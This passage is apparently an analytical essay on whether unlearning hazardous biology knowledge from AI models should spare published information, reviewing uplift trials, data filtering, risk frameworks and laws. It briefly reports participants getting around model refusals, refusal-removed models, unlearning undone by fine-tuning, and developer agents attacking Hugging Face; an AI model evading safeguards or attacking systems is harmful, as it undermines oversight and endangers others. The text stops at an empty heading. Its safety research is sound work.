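Unpublished knowledge should stay removed longer than published knowledge, because nobody can search for or retrain a model on text they can't obtain. This is a good argument for the restriction, and it doesn't depend on how much collateral loss removal causes. The argument is weaker for knowledge that a model can work out again from published facts. Availability is also a matter of degree, because a published paper that nobody finds or collects can't be used to restore the knowledge either.

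### What this implies for the reduced model

Neither agent study measured R, the success rate with the internet and the reduced model, because no people took part, but both help predict when R will be close to M, the rate with the full model. For a single fact that an agent can find with one obvious search, R should be nearly as high as M, so removal prevents very little.

Removal has more effect when the model has no search tool, as when someone runs it offline on their own computer. The user can still search, but has to find the right text and recognise its importance without the model's help, so R depends much more on the user's own skill.

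A developer that hosts a model can also let it search while blocking hazardous results. Removal is still useful because the block doesn't stop the model from reciting what it learned in training, but removal alone doesn't stop it from reading what it finds. The developer of an open model can't rely on such a block, since users choose the model's tools.

Even when search is available, it can work poorly because the source is obscure, uses unfamiliar terms or is no longer online. In such cases R may stay well below M, especially in long tasks where neither the user nor the model detects that something is missing. This advantage is likely to shrink as agents get better at searching, probably first for the facts that are easiest to find.

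## Human trials that compare AI help with the internet alone

In several trials since 2023, researchers have given people difficult biology tasks. Some participants could use only the web, while others could also use a language model. These trials estimate S, the success rate without the model, and M, the success rate with the full model.

The case for limiting unlearning to non-public knowledge starts from the claim that someone who wants to misuse a published fact can look it up. These trials test that claim. If people could find and use the public text that models learn from just as well on their own, the two groups would score about the same. If the group with AI help did clearly better, the model would have given those participants help that they didn't get from the internet alone, though the result wouldn't show why. Equal scores support the restriction only if the trial was large enough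 to detect a difference that matters.

### Attack plans written with the models of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first such trials, run at RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three played attackers in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and the other two could also use one of two unnamed language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), so a plan that was weak in either respect scored badly.

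Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans written without one scored 3.52. Most plans scored between 2 and 5, and none was good enough to carry out. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), but with only 12 teams, it would have had to be very large to reach significance. The published scores imply a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better.

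One of the models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The trial therefore partly measured the effect of refusal training. Developers want removal to work when refusals fail, so for that purpose M should be the success rate with a model that answers.

Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different skills. One knew language models well but lacked biological or operational experience, and it wrote the highest-scoring of all 15 plans. The researchers credit the biological part of the plan mainly to careful reading of published research, with little help from the model. However, only four experts scored this plan, and it skipped a formal review in which the other plans lost more than half a point on average, so it might not otherwise have come first. The other two teams knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third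 from last, although they had models too. Apparently, only one of the three non-specialist teams could make good use of the literature, though all had the same internet access.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of an attack, in a session of up to five hours. Graders who didn't know which participants had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

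GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy and skipped the correction. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial could detect only very large effects.

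The experts and students used different models, so their results don't show that experts benefit more. OpenAI gave the experts a version that answered hazardous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Neither version could browse the web.

OpenAI also found that dangerous material, including methods and troubleshooting advice, was easier to find online than it had expected. Yet biological attacks are rare, making up 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years in a database that Mouton and colleagues cite. OpenAI infers that a lack of laboratory access and expertise is more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. If that is right, 1a3orn's Blocker Principle counts against removal in general.

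### The developers' later planning trials

Anthropic ran its own planning trial for the models it released in May 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

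*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the uplift in that trial as 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. These effects are much larger than those RAND or OpenAI found, though groups of this size leave the estimates very uncertain. A ratio also doesn't show the absolute scores. A rise from 10% to 25% of the available marks and a rise from 30% to 75% are both 2.5-fold, but only the second might bring someone close to a workable plan.

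Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger safeguards that the company introduced with Opus 4. Anthropic called their introduction precautionary. It said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help novices, but it did not claim that novices could now succeed. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* called the decision largely justified. It also argued that existing evaluations missed physical obstacles, and that answering the sceptics would probably take trials with people doing physical work.

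Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a trial in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons. Supporters of the restriction would expect no confirmed gain in fields that people can already learn well from the internet. The radiological result suggests that not every field can be learned that well online.

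None of the trial's three groups used a model with knowledge removed. One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and the third planned without it and then used it to revise the plan on a second day. No group revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come partly from the extra time.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body rather than an AI developer, has published a larger effect. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

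OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each tested their own model, chose the design and decided what to publish. Outside graders make the scores more trustworthy, but they don't affect those choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, came with a review of developers' reports. Gupta and colleagues note that no single report met the standard's criteria.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

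*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of work. Ten people without a scientific background took written tests, alternating between access to language models and access to only the web. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one long coding or design task each, with or without models. Participants with AI access could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, as did participants without AI access.

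Access to models raised the mean score on three of the eight sets of tasks from about 5% to just over 17% of the maximum. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy with models was about three and a half times accuracy without them.

| Test | Internet alone | Internet and models | Experts with internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
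| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Long-Form Virology (key paper supplied) | 0.582 | 0.534 | not given |

On the first test, which focuses on tacit knowledge, novices with only the web got about one question in 20 right. They mostly couldn't find or use whatever was published about those questions. This is good evidence against assuming that published information is available to novices.

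The result is weaker evidence about what the novices could then do, because they could copy a model's answer. Models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which also makes the comparison with them less striking.

The last row matters most for the restriction. In that test, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key published paper, and the group with models did no better. The researchers suggest that supplying the paper meant participants had to read rather than search the literature. If so, much of the models' usual advantage came from providing what the literature contains, and any tool that finds the right paper could provide much of that advantage too. But this was one set of tasks, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to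 answer.

When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants with access to models chose explaining concepts, 25% chose finding information and 12% chose detecting errors. However, the team's analysis of their answers suggests that correcting major errors may have accounted for more of the improvement than explaining concepts did. This matters because unlearning is more likely to take away a model's ability to correct errors than its ability to explain concepts.

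### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in the summer of 2025.

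The five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

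The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial therefore found no evidence that models helped people complete all three tasks (p = 0.759).

The trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect, though, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17.5%).

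The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences in task success was significant in the full sample. Growing cells came closest, with 68.8% succeeding with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner at this task. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rates was larger and significant (79.7% against 62.5%). That comparison may be biased because it leaves out people who dropped out, and models may have influenced who stayed.

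Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that using a model multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to help that more than doubles success. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome. But it agrees with their finding that, for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people completed the step with models than without.

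If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, and AI help multiplies that rate by 1.4, then 28% would succeed with AI help. Removing the hazardous knowledge from the model could then lower the success rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People with access to models found them less helpful by the end than in the second week, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped them. On the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Using models more didn't predict success at growing cells.

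This supports part of the case for restricting unlearning to non-public knowledge. Five novices completed the central tasks with public sources alone, so they could both find the published information and use it. But more than 90% of each group failed to complete all three tasks, whether they had only the internet or a mid-2025 model.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran an earlier, much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants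 who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices can do without expert help.

### Why better plans may not mean better laboratory work

A language model can write much of a participant's plan, so graders can reward a plan that the participant couldn't carry out. OpenAI suggests that its participants' answers may have been more complete with GPT-4 partly because models write long answers, while people who search don't record every detail they find.

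Laboratory work needs skills that are hard to convey in writing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. YouTube may have been popular with the novices because they needed to watch someone do the work. Models can also be wrong about the equipment in front of the user. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A grader reading that instruction in a plan might miss the mistake, which would be obvious to someone at the machine.

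A long sequence of tasks also makes help hard to detect. Suppose a model raises the chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 12.5%, an odds ratio of about 2. Hong and colleagues had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so a model could have given useful help at every stage without producing a statistically significant result.

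Planning trials can measure some kinds of help that a laboratory trial misses. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and told participants what to achieve, so their trial did not measure help with choosing a goal, obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Participants also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, which may have let the internet-only group make up for a slower start. A real attacker might have more time but would probably have worse equipment.

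### Newer models and a changing baseline

The models in these trials are now old. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because later biology tools make fewer errors and people are learning to use models better. In a 2026 report covered by the radio station WDBO, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer be certain of this for its current models. Anthropic was describing help for experts, whereas Hong and colleagues tested novices, but its statement is another reason not to use the small effects from 2025 to predict the effects of later models.

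The internet-only baseline is changing too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that people in a control group may use commercial models after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. If people in the control group use AI, a trial will tend to underestimate how much models add to a web without AI.

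The internet alone may also be the wrong comparison for a single developer. An attacker who can't get an answer from one company's model can try another company's, or an open model. Removing a published fact from one model therefore prevents less harm than a trial against the internet alone would suggest.

### The missing third group

None of these trials measured R, the success rate with the internet and the reduced model, and no other published trial appears to have done so. They therefore give only M − S. The 12 points that novices gained in the trial by Zhang and colleagues could be almost entirely M − R, the part that removal can avert, if they came from facts the models had learned, or almost entirely R − S if they came from explanation and better searching.

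A trial with a third group could separate the two without any hazardous material:

1. Choose a harmless specialist subject, such as repairing old electronics, and list published facts that range from easy to find to very obscure.
2. Prepare two versions of one capable model, one with those facts and one without, and check that they perform equally well on neighbouring subjects.
3. Randomly assign people to the internet alone, the internet with the full model, or the internet with the reduced model. Give both models the same search tool.
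4. Set long tasks that depend on the listed facts but don't mention them, so that people have to discover what they are missing.
5. Compare M − R for the easily found facts with M − R for the obscure ones.

Supporters of the restriction should expect M − R to be close to zero for both kinds of fact. If it were close to zero only for easily found facts, a rule that exempts all published facts from unlearning would be too broad.

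The third group would also fix a weakness in the existing trials. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no placebo for a language model, so participants know whether they are using a model, and their expectations may affect how they perform. In a three-group trial, people with the reduced model needn't know that it lacks anything.

Making the reduced model would be difficult. O'Brien and colleagues trained a suitable pair of filtered and unfiltered models, but both are small and had no chat training. Unlearning could produce a reduced version of a much stronger model, but it may also damage related knowledge. M − R would then include that damage, making removal look more effective than it was.

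The trial would also need many people. If the full model raised success to 28% and the reduced model raised it to 20%, researchers would need about 440 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the reduced model raised success to 24% instead, they would need about 1,900 in each group. Hong and colleagues had 77 in their larger group, so a laboratory trial on this scale is probably unrealistic. Computer-based tasks would be much cheaper, especially if each person did many of them and switched between conditions, as the ten people without scientific backgrounds did in Zhang and colleagues' study.

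## What developers and lawmakers do about published information

No trial has measured how well people do with a model that lacks hazardous knowledge, but developers still have to decide what goes into their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described filtering out some text based on how hazardous it was, and neither describes checking whether people could find it elsewhere. Public availability matters much more in some laws and in the documents that define when a model is too dangerous to release.

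### What developers disclose about their filters

OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in 2025. According to the model card, *gpt-oss*, the company reused filters from GPT-4o to screen the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology-related datasets.

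Halving the biology data apparently made little difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests whose biology data hadn't been cut in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering had not led to "easy wins". They also inferred, more hopefully, that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

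Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. That seems too strong. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer removes half of them, the model still trains on it about five times. The comparison also tested this halving of biology text in general, and o4-mini may well have gone through the GPT-4o filters too. If so, both models lacked the same hazardous documents, and we can't infer the filters' effect from their scores.

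Anthropic has described its work in more detail in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed documents that scored above a threshold and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The most accurate of their six kinds of classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on a whole training set, so they relied on a much smaller model. Adding Sonnet as a second check on the documents the small model flagged didn't help. The resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

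The researchers compared the classifiers on synthetic documents, which they suspect differ from real web pages. To make the harmful documents, they had a version of Claude without refusals answer questions from WMDP, a benchmark whose questions experts had judged safe to publish. They then used WMDP again to test the finished models. The same benchmark therefore determined both what a good filter should catch and whether the filter had worked. A developer who selects a filter this way will mostly remove public knowledge.

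At the threshold Chen and colleagues selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter thus removed a third of the knowledge the test could detect, from models that had little to begin with. Scores on harmless tests, including natural science, did not drop significantly. Rathi and Radford described this work as robust, but Chen and colleagues left it to future research to measure how much of the knowledge fine-tuning or prompting would restore. They present the filter as an experiment and don't say that Anthropic's released models use it.

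Outsiders have a hard time learning more. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered and how much computation it used to do so, which makes it difficult to explain why some filters work and others don't. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributes this to competition and copyright worries.

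There is a safety argument for some of the secrecy, since a list of the dropped documents would show an attacker what to read. That argument doesn't apply to the number of documents or to test scores before and after. O'Brien and colleagues published both and withheld the text.

Filtering may also be a fairly small part of developers' plans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post written after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, describes four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Filtering isn't one of them, though the post is mostly about controlling what models do and less about what they know.

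### The baseline in risk frameworks

Several developers have published risk frameworks that commit them to safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not already be caused with existing tools and resources "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A harm can therefore be net new if a novice couldn't already cause it, even if a trained virologist could by using published papers.

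OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework helped inform these criteria. Meta similarly reserved its most severe category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

For biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That baseline includes search engines, journals and textbooks, but not chatbots like ChatGPT. A model adds nothing if it only repeats what a novice would have found in 2021, but helping the novice find, understand or assemble the same published material counts. This is close to the definition of uplift used in the human trials.

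Measuring against a fixed date shows the combined effect of successive releases. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed at some task with the tools of 2021, and five companies in turn release models that each raise the rate by 3 percentage points. Each release looks nearly harmless compared with the model before it, but the last one brings the rate to 25%, 15 points higher than in 2021.

OpenAI also used a baseline that changes over time when it assessed gpt-oss for release. Because a developer can't do much about an open model after release, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technologies. They compared gpt-oss with three open models from other companies, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one open model already scored at or near the level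 of gpt-oss. They judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

OpenAI could have used the same argument against filtering gpt-oss's training data at all, since an attacker can use another open model. It filtered the data anyway, and I don't think this was inconsistent, because it already had the filters and knew it could never recall the weights after releasing them.

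The *Preparedness Framework* also lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. A published paper doesn't permit such a change, because the baseline already includes papers.

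The framework has much less on what to remove from a dangerous model than on how to judge whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI lists "unlearning or training-data filtering" among the safeguards a company could use to erase "specific risk-enabling knowledge". Knowledge fits that description if it enables a risk, and published knowledge can do that. OpenAI also notes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability, so removal is one option among many.

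The High threshold concerns the whole uplift, M − S, while removal can avert only M − R. A model that crossed the threshold because it explains things well would still be over it after the developer had removed every virology paper. OpenAI requires evidence that a safeguard works, such as attempts by experts to get around it. These attempts could expose the problem, but only if the experts gave the reduced model a search tool.

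The wording of these criteria may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after a new model came close to the critical threshold for computer security.

### Novel weapons and secret information

In 2026 Anthropic began using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with non-novel weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI divides its levels similarly, and its High level concerns novices and known threats. A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process for a regulated or new threat without human help.

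The division between known and novel weapons partly matches the division between public and non-public information. Information about known weapons is often in print, and nobody has published instructions for a weapon that nobody has invented. But "novel" describes the weapon, not the information about it, so a weapon can be known while some information about it is unpublished.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of an old threat that still depends on non-public information. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* notes that basic information about their design is in public sources, but that the information and expertise needed to build a working weapon are significant and classified. A developer that restricts unlearning to non-public knowledge could still remove the classified information. Conversely, a model could derive a new threat from published facts. That threat would belong under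 CB-2, even though the restriction would prevent the developer from removing those facts.

The thresholds also don't treat known weapons as harmless. Possible help to novices was Anthropic's reason for strengthening its safeguards with Claude Opus 4.

Secrecy also creates a practical problem, because a developer can't write a forget set of things it isn't allowed to read. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a similar problem, which arose when the company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, to build a classifier that screens conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, ran them through the classifier and gave the agency the results. The agency confirmed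 that the scores matched the correct labels, and the two refined the classifier over several rounds.

This arrangement screened prompts and did not remove any knowledge from the model. An agency could use a similar one to look for unpublished knowledge, by questioning a model in private and telling the developer only the overall score. The developer would learn that its model contained knowledge it shouldn't, but would still have no text to unlearn.

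### Exemptions for public information in the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk excludes information that a model outputs if the information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

Both halves of the exemption make it narrower than the restriction it appears to write into law. A model might tell the owner of the tape recorder the length of the drive belt, which the newsletter also gives in nearly the same form. Or it might give her a complete repair procedure that warns her about the change of motor. No public source contains anything similar to that procedure, even though every fact in it is in print. On a natural reading, the exemption covers the first answer but not the second,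 though a court might read it more broadly.

Under the wording about foundation models, a developer can't call an answer public just because a rival's chatbot also gives it. The baseline is therefore less likely to drift than it would be if new models were compared with existing ones.

The exemption determines which risks a developer has to account for under the Act. It doesn't require the developer to keep public virology in its training data or to remove anything else. OpenAI's documents also separate legal compliance from the company's own approach to serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements, including California's, and states that the *Preparedness Framework* may use a different definition of catastrophic risk. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework*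 as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

US export controls have an older and broader exemption. The Commerce Department's rules don't cover unclassified technology that has been "published", which means the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a public library, an open conference or a public website. The State Department's rules for military technology have a comparable exclusion for information in the "public domain". Both exemptions come close to using the weakest sense of "publicly available". The German thesis on playback heads would qualify if it were in an open library, even if no one could find it or understand it.

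Exempting published information makes sense for export controls, because requiring a licence to share what foreigners can read in a library would burden researchers and keep nothing from anyone. That main reason doesn't apply to training data, since leaving a document out of a training set stops nobody from reading it. The review of WMDP against the export rules concerned whether its creators could publish the questions, and left open whether a model should be able to answer them. The rules also treat sharing a public fact and helping someone use it as separate acts. They restrict what Americans may knowingly do to support foreign weapons programmes, and using only published information is not a general defence.

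Proposals in 2026 to control biological data would restrict access to certain new datasets and leave already released data open. The practical case for this is sound. Nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of laboratories have copied, and trying to would disrupt a lot of ordinary research. An unreleased dataset has few copies and a known owner, who can decide who may use it.

Such proposals mainly address models trained directly on biological measurements, which pose a different problem from a chatbot that has read virology papers. Still, the proposals would make the restriction easier to follow, because a controlled dataset would have a custodian and a list of contents, so a developer could check that no copy had leaked into its training data.

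### Guidance for open-weight models

Developers who publish their weights have the strongest reason to care about removal, because they can't monitor users or block answers afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote guidance for them, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, on behalf of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. They rank filtering training data among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. They have much less confidence in unlearning. Researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

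Tse and colleagues also point out that a filtered model can still use hazardous information from a search tool, and that researchers haven't yet established which training texts lead to which capabilities. They recommend combining filtering with other defences.

The guidance also tells developers to compare an open model with existing tools and closed models, and considers the added risk minimal if the model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It applies this reasoning to the release of a whole model and doesn't suggest using it to choose which documents to filter, although the reasoning seems to support limiting unlearning to hazardous knowledge that isn't public. It also warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable by itself.

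Z.AI's 2026 release of GLM-5.3 shows another way to gain time. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This temporary structured access lets a developer find hazardous knowledge in the model and decide what to do about it before releasing the weights, after which the decision is final.

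Casper and colleagues suggest, based on the studies so far, that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can produce a durable safeguard, while filtering out a niche topic does not. One plausible reason is that a model can work out much of a niche topic from the rest of the field. This counts against the restriction, because sparing everything published would leave developers only very narrow targets, the kind with the worst record. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, though, and the niche topics in them were not secret.

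They list two further open questions. One is whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computers is to defending them. The other is whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from text that a filter has approved as benign. If they can, every filter has a gap, but it would be widest for a developer who had approved all published text in advance.

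## How to choose targets by availability and averted risk

A developer who grades targets by averted risk can go topic by topic and remove a topic if

H × (M − R) > C

M is still an attacker's chance of success with the full model, and R is the chance with the reduced model. H is the harm for each percentage point of success, and C is the collateral loss, measured in the same units as the harm.

M − R is hard to measure directly, but we can partly predict it from how easily a non-expert can find the information and how much expertise it takes to use it. If anyone can find a fact in a minute, R will be close to M. If only a trained virologist could use it, M and R will both be low for novices, unless the model supplies the missing expertise. Both factors are already used to predict M − R, so neither should count again as a separate reason. Publication therefore makes a fact a poor target only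 to the extent that it brings R close to M.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covers part of this with a working scheme that sorts biology into three sets: narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should never learn; dual-use research of concern, which verified scientists should have access to; and related biology, which everyone should get answers about. The criteria are biosecurity impact, misuse potential and scientific necessity, which correspond roughly to H and C. The scheme accounts for availability only by putting commonly known information about risky topics in the third set. It does not estimate M − R, so two equally hazardous topics can land in the same set even if a novice could look up one in a minute and would never find the other.

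### Measuring each quantity

To measure availability, researchers can give novices an hour to solve a problem using a search engine with its AI features switched off. The problem should be described in everyday words. In the tape recorder example, participants should be given "black smears on the tape" rather than the chemists' name for it. The researchers count how many people find a text that solves the problem and how many of those recognise that it does. Testing with real hazards would train participants in hazardous knowledge, so most tests should use harmless facts that match the hazardous ones in type of source, amount of jargon and number of copies online.

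Researchers can test how much expertise a text requires by giving it to trained people and novices and asking both to do a harmless version of the task. If the trained people succeed and the novices don't, finding the text wasn't the novices' main obstacle. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future laboratory studies focus more on how AI helps people and less on statistical significance. That would be useful here, because someone who succeeded when a model explained a paper would probably also have succeeded with a model that had undergone unlearning.

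A simple first step in estimating M − R is to give the full and reduced models the same questions closed-book, with a search tool, and open-book. If the reduced model does badly closed-book but catches up with search, removal will avert little. If it catches up only when given the text, the information is hard to find and removal may avert more. These scores cover single questions, so a promising target would still need the three-group trial with a removed-knowledge group. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a partial precedent, in which OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse. A similar trial could use a version without the target knowledge.

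A developer can sometimes skip that trial. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) frames the key question as whether language models add to what is already easily available. That uplift, M − S, is a rough upper limit on M − R, so if it is worth less than the collateral loss, the developer can leave the topic in the model.

R is higher because attackers can also use other companies' models. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 398 prompts that they think models should refuse to answer for the general public, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of them. They didn't check whether the answers were right, so this is an upper limit on the information people could get. When Reflection AI assessed Beam, it tested whether novices got more help from Beam than from Kimi K3, another open model, in writing an attack plan. An expert graded the plans on 14 weighted indicators. That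 comparison is useful for deciding whether to release Beam. To decide what to remove from it, Reflection AI would have to compare Beam with a version that has the knowledge removed, and let both groups use Kimi K3.

If every developer reasoned this way, though, each could cite the others' inaction to justify its own, and nobody would remove anything. It makes sense to estimate M − R twice, once for removal by one company and once for removal by all the leading companies. A large gap between the estimates is a reason for a common standard, which Marshall and colleagues also want.

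Harm is the hardest quantity to estimate. *SciHazard* (2026) rates questions on five levels of severity by combining the hazard of the subject with the asker's apparent intent. Consensus labels from three language models matched experts' labels 91.38% of the time, so sorting a long list of topics this way may be practical. But intent can't be used to rate a fact, because the same fact can come up in both defensive and offensive questions. The levels are also only ranks, so they don't show how much worse level 4 is than level 3. A developer needs rough estimates of how much damage one successful attempt would do and how many serious attempts there would be.

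Tests on neighbouring harmless subjects measure how much harmless knowledge unlearning also removes. The open set in *BioTIER* has 144 prompts, and 10 of its 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts it refused clustered in the themes near the boundary. *BioTIER* measures whether a model answers, so anyone using it to test unlearning would also have to grade the answers for accuracy.

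*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) likewise argues that evaluators must measure the useful performance a safeguard preserves and the legitimate access it restricts. It adds that labelling an answer "redacted" doesn't show what information is left in it. Converting lost test points into units of C then requires judging how many people would have used the knowledge and what it was worth to them.

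### A worked example

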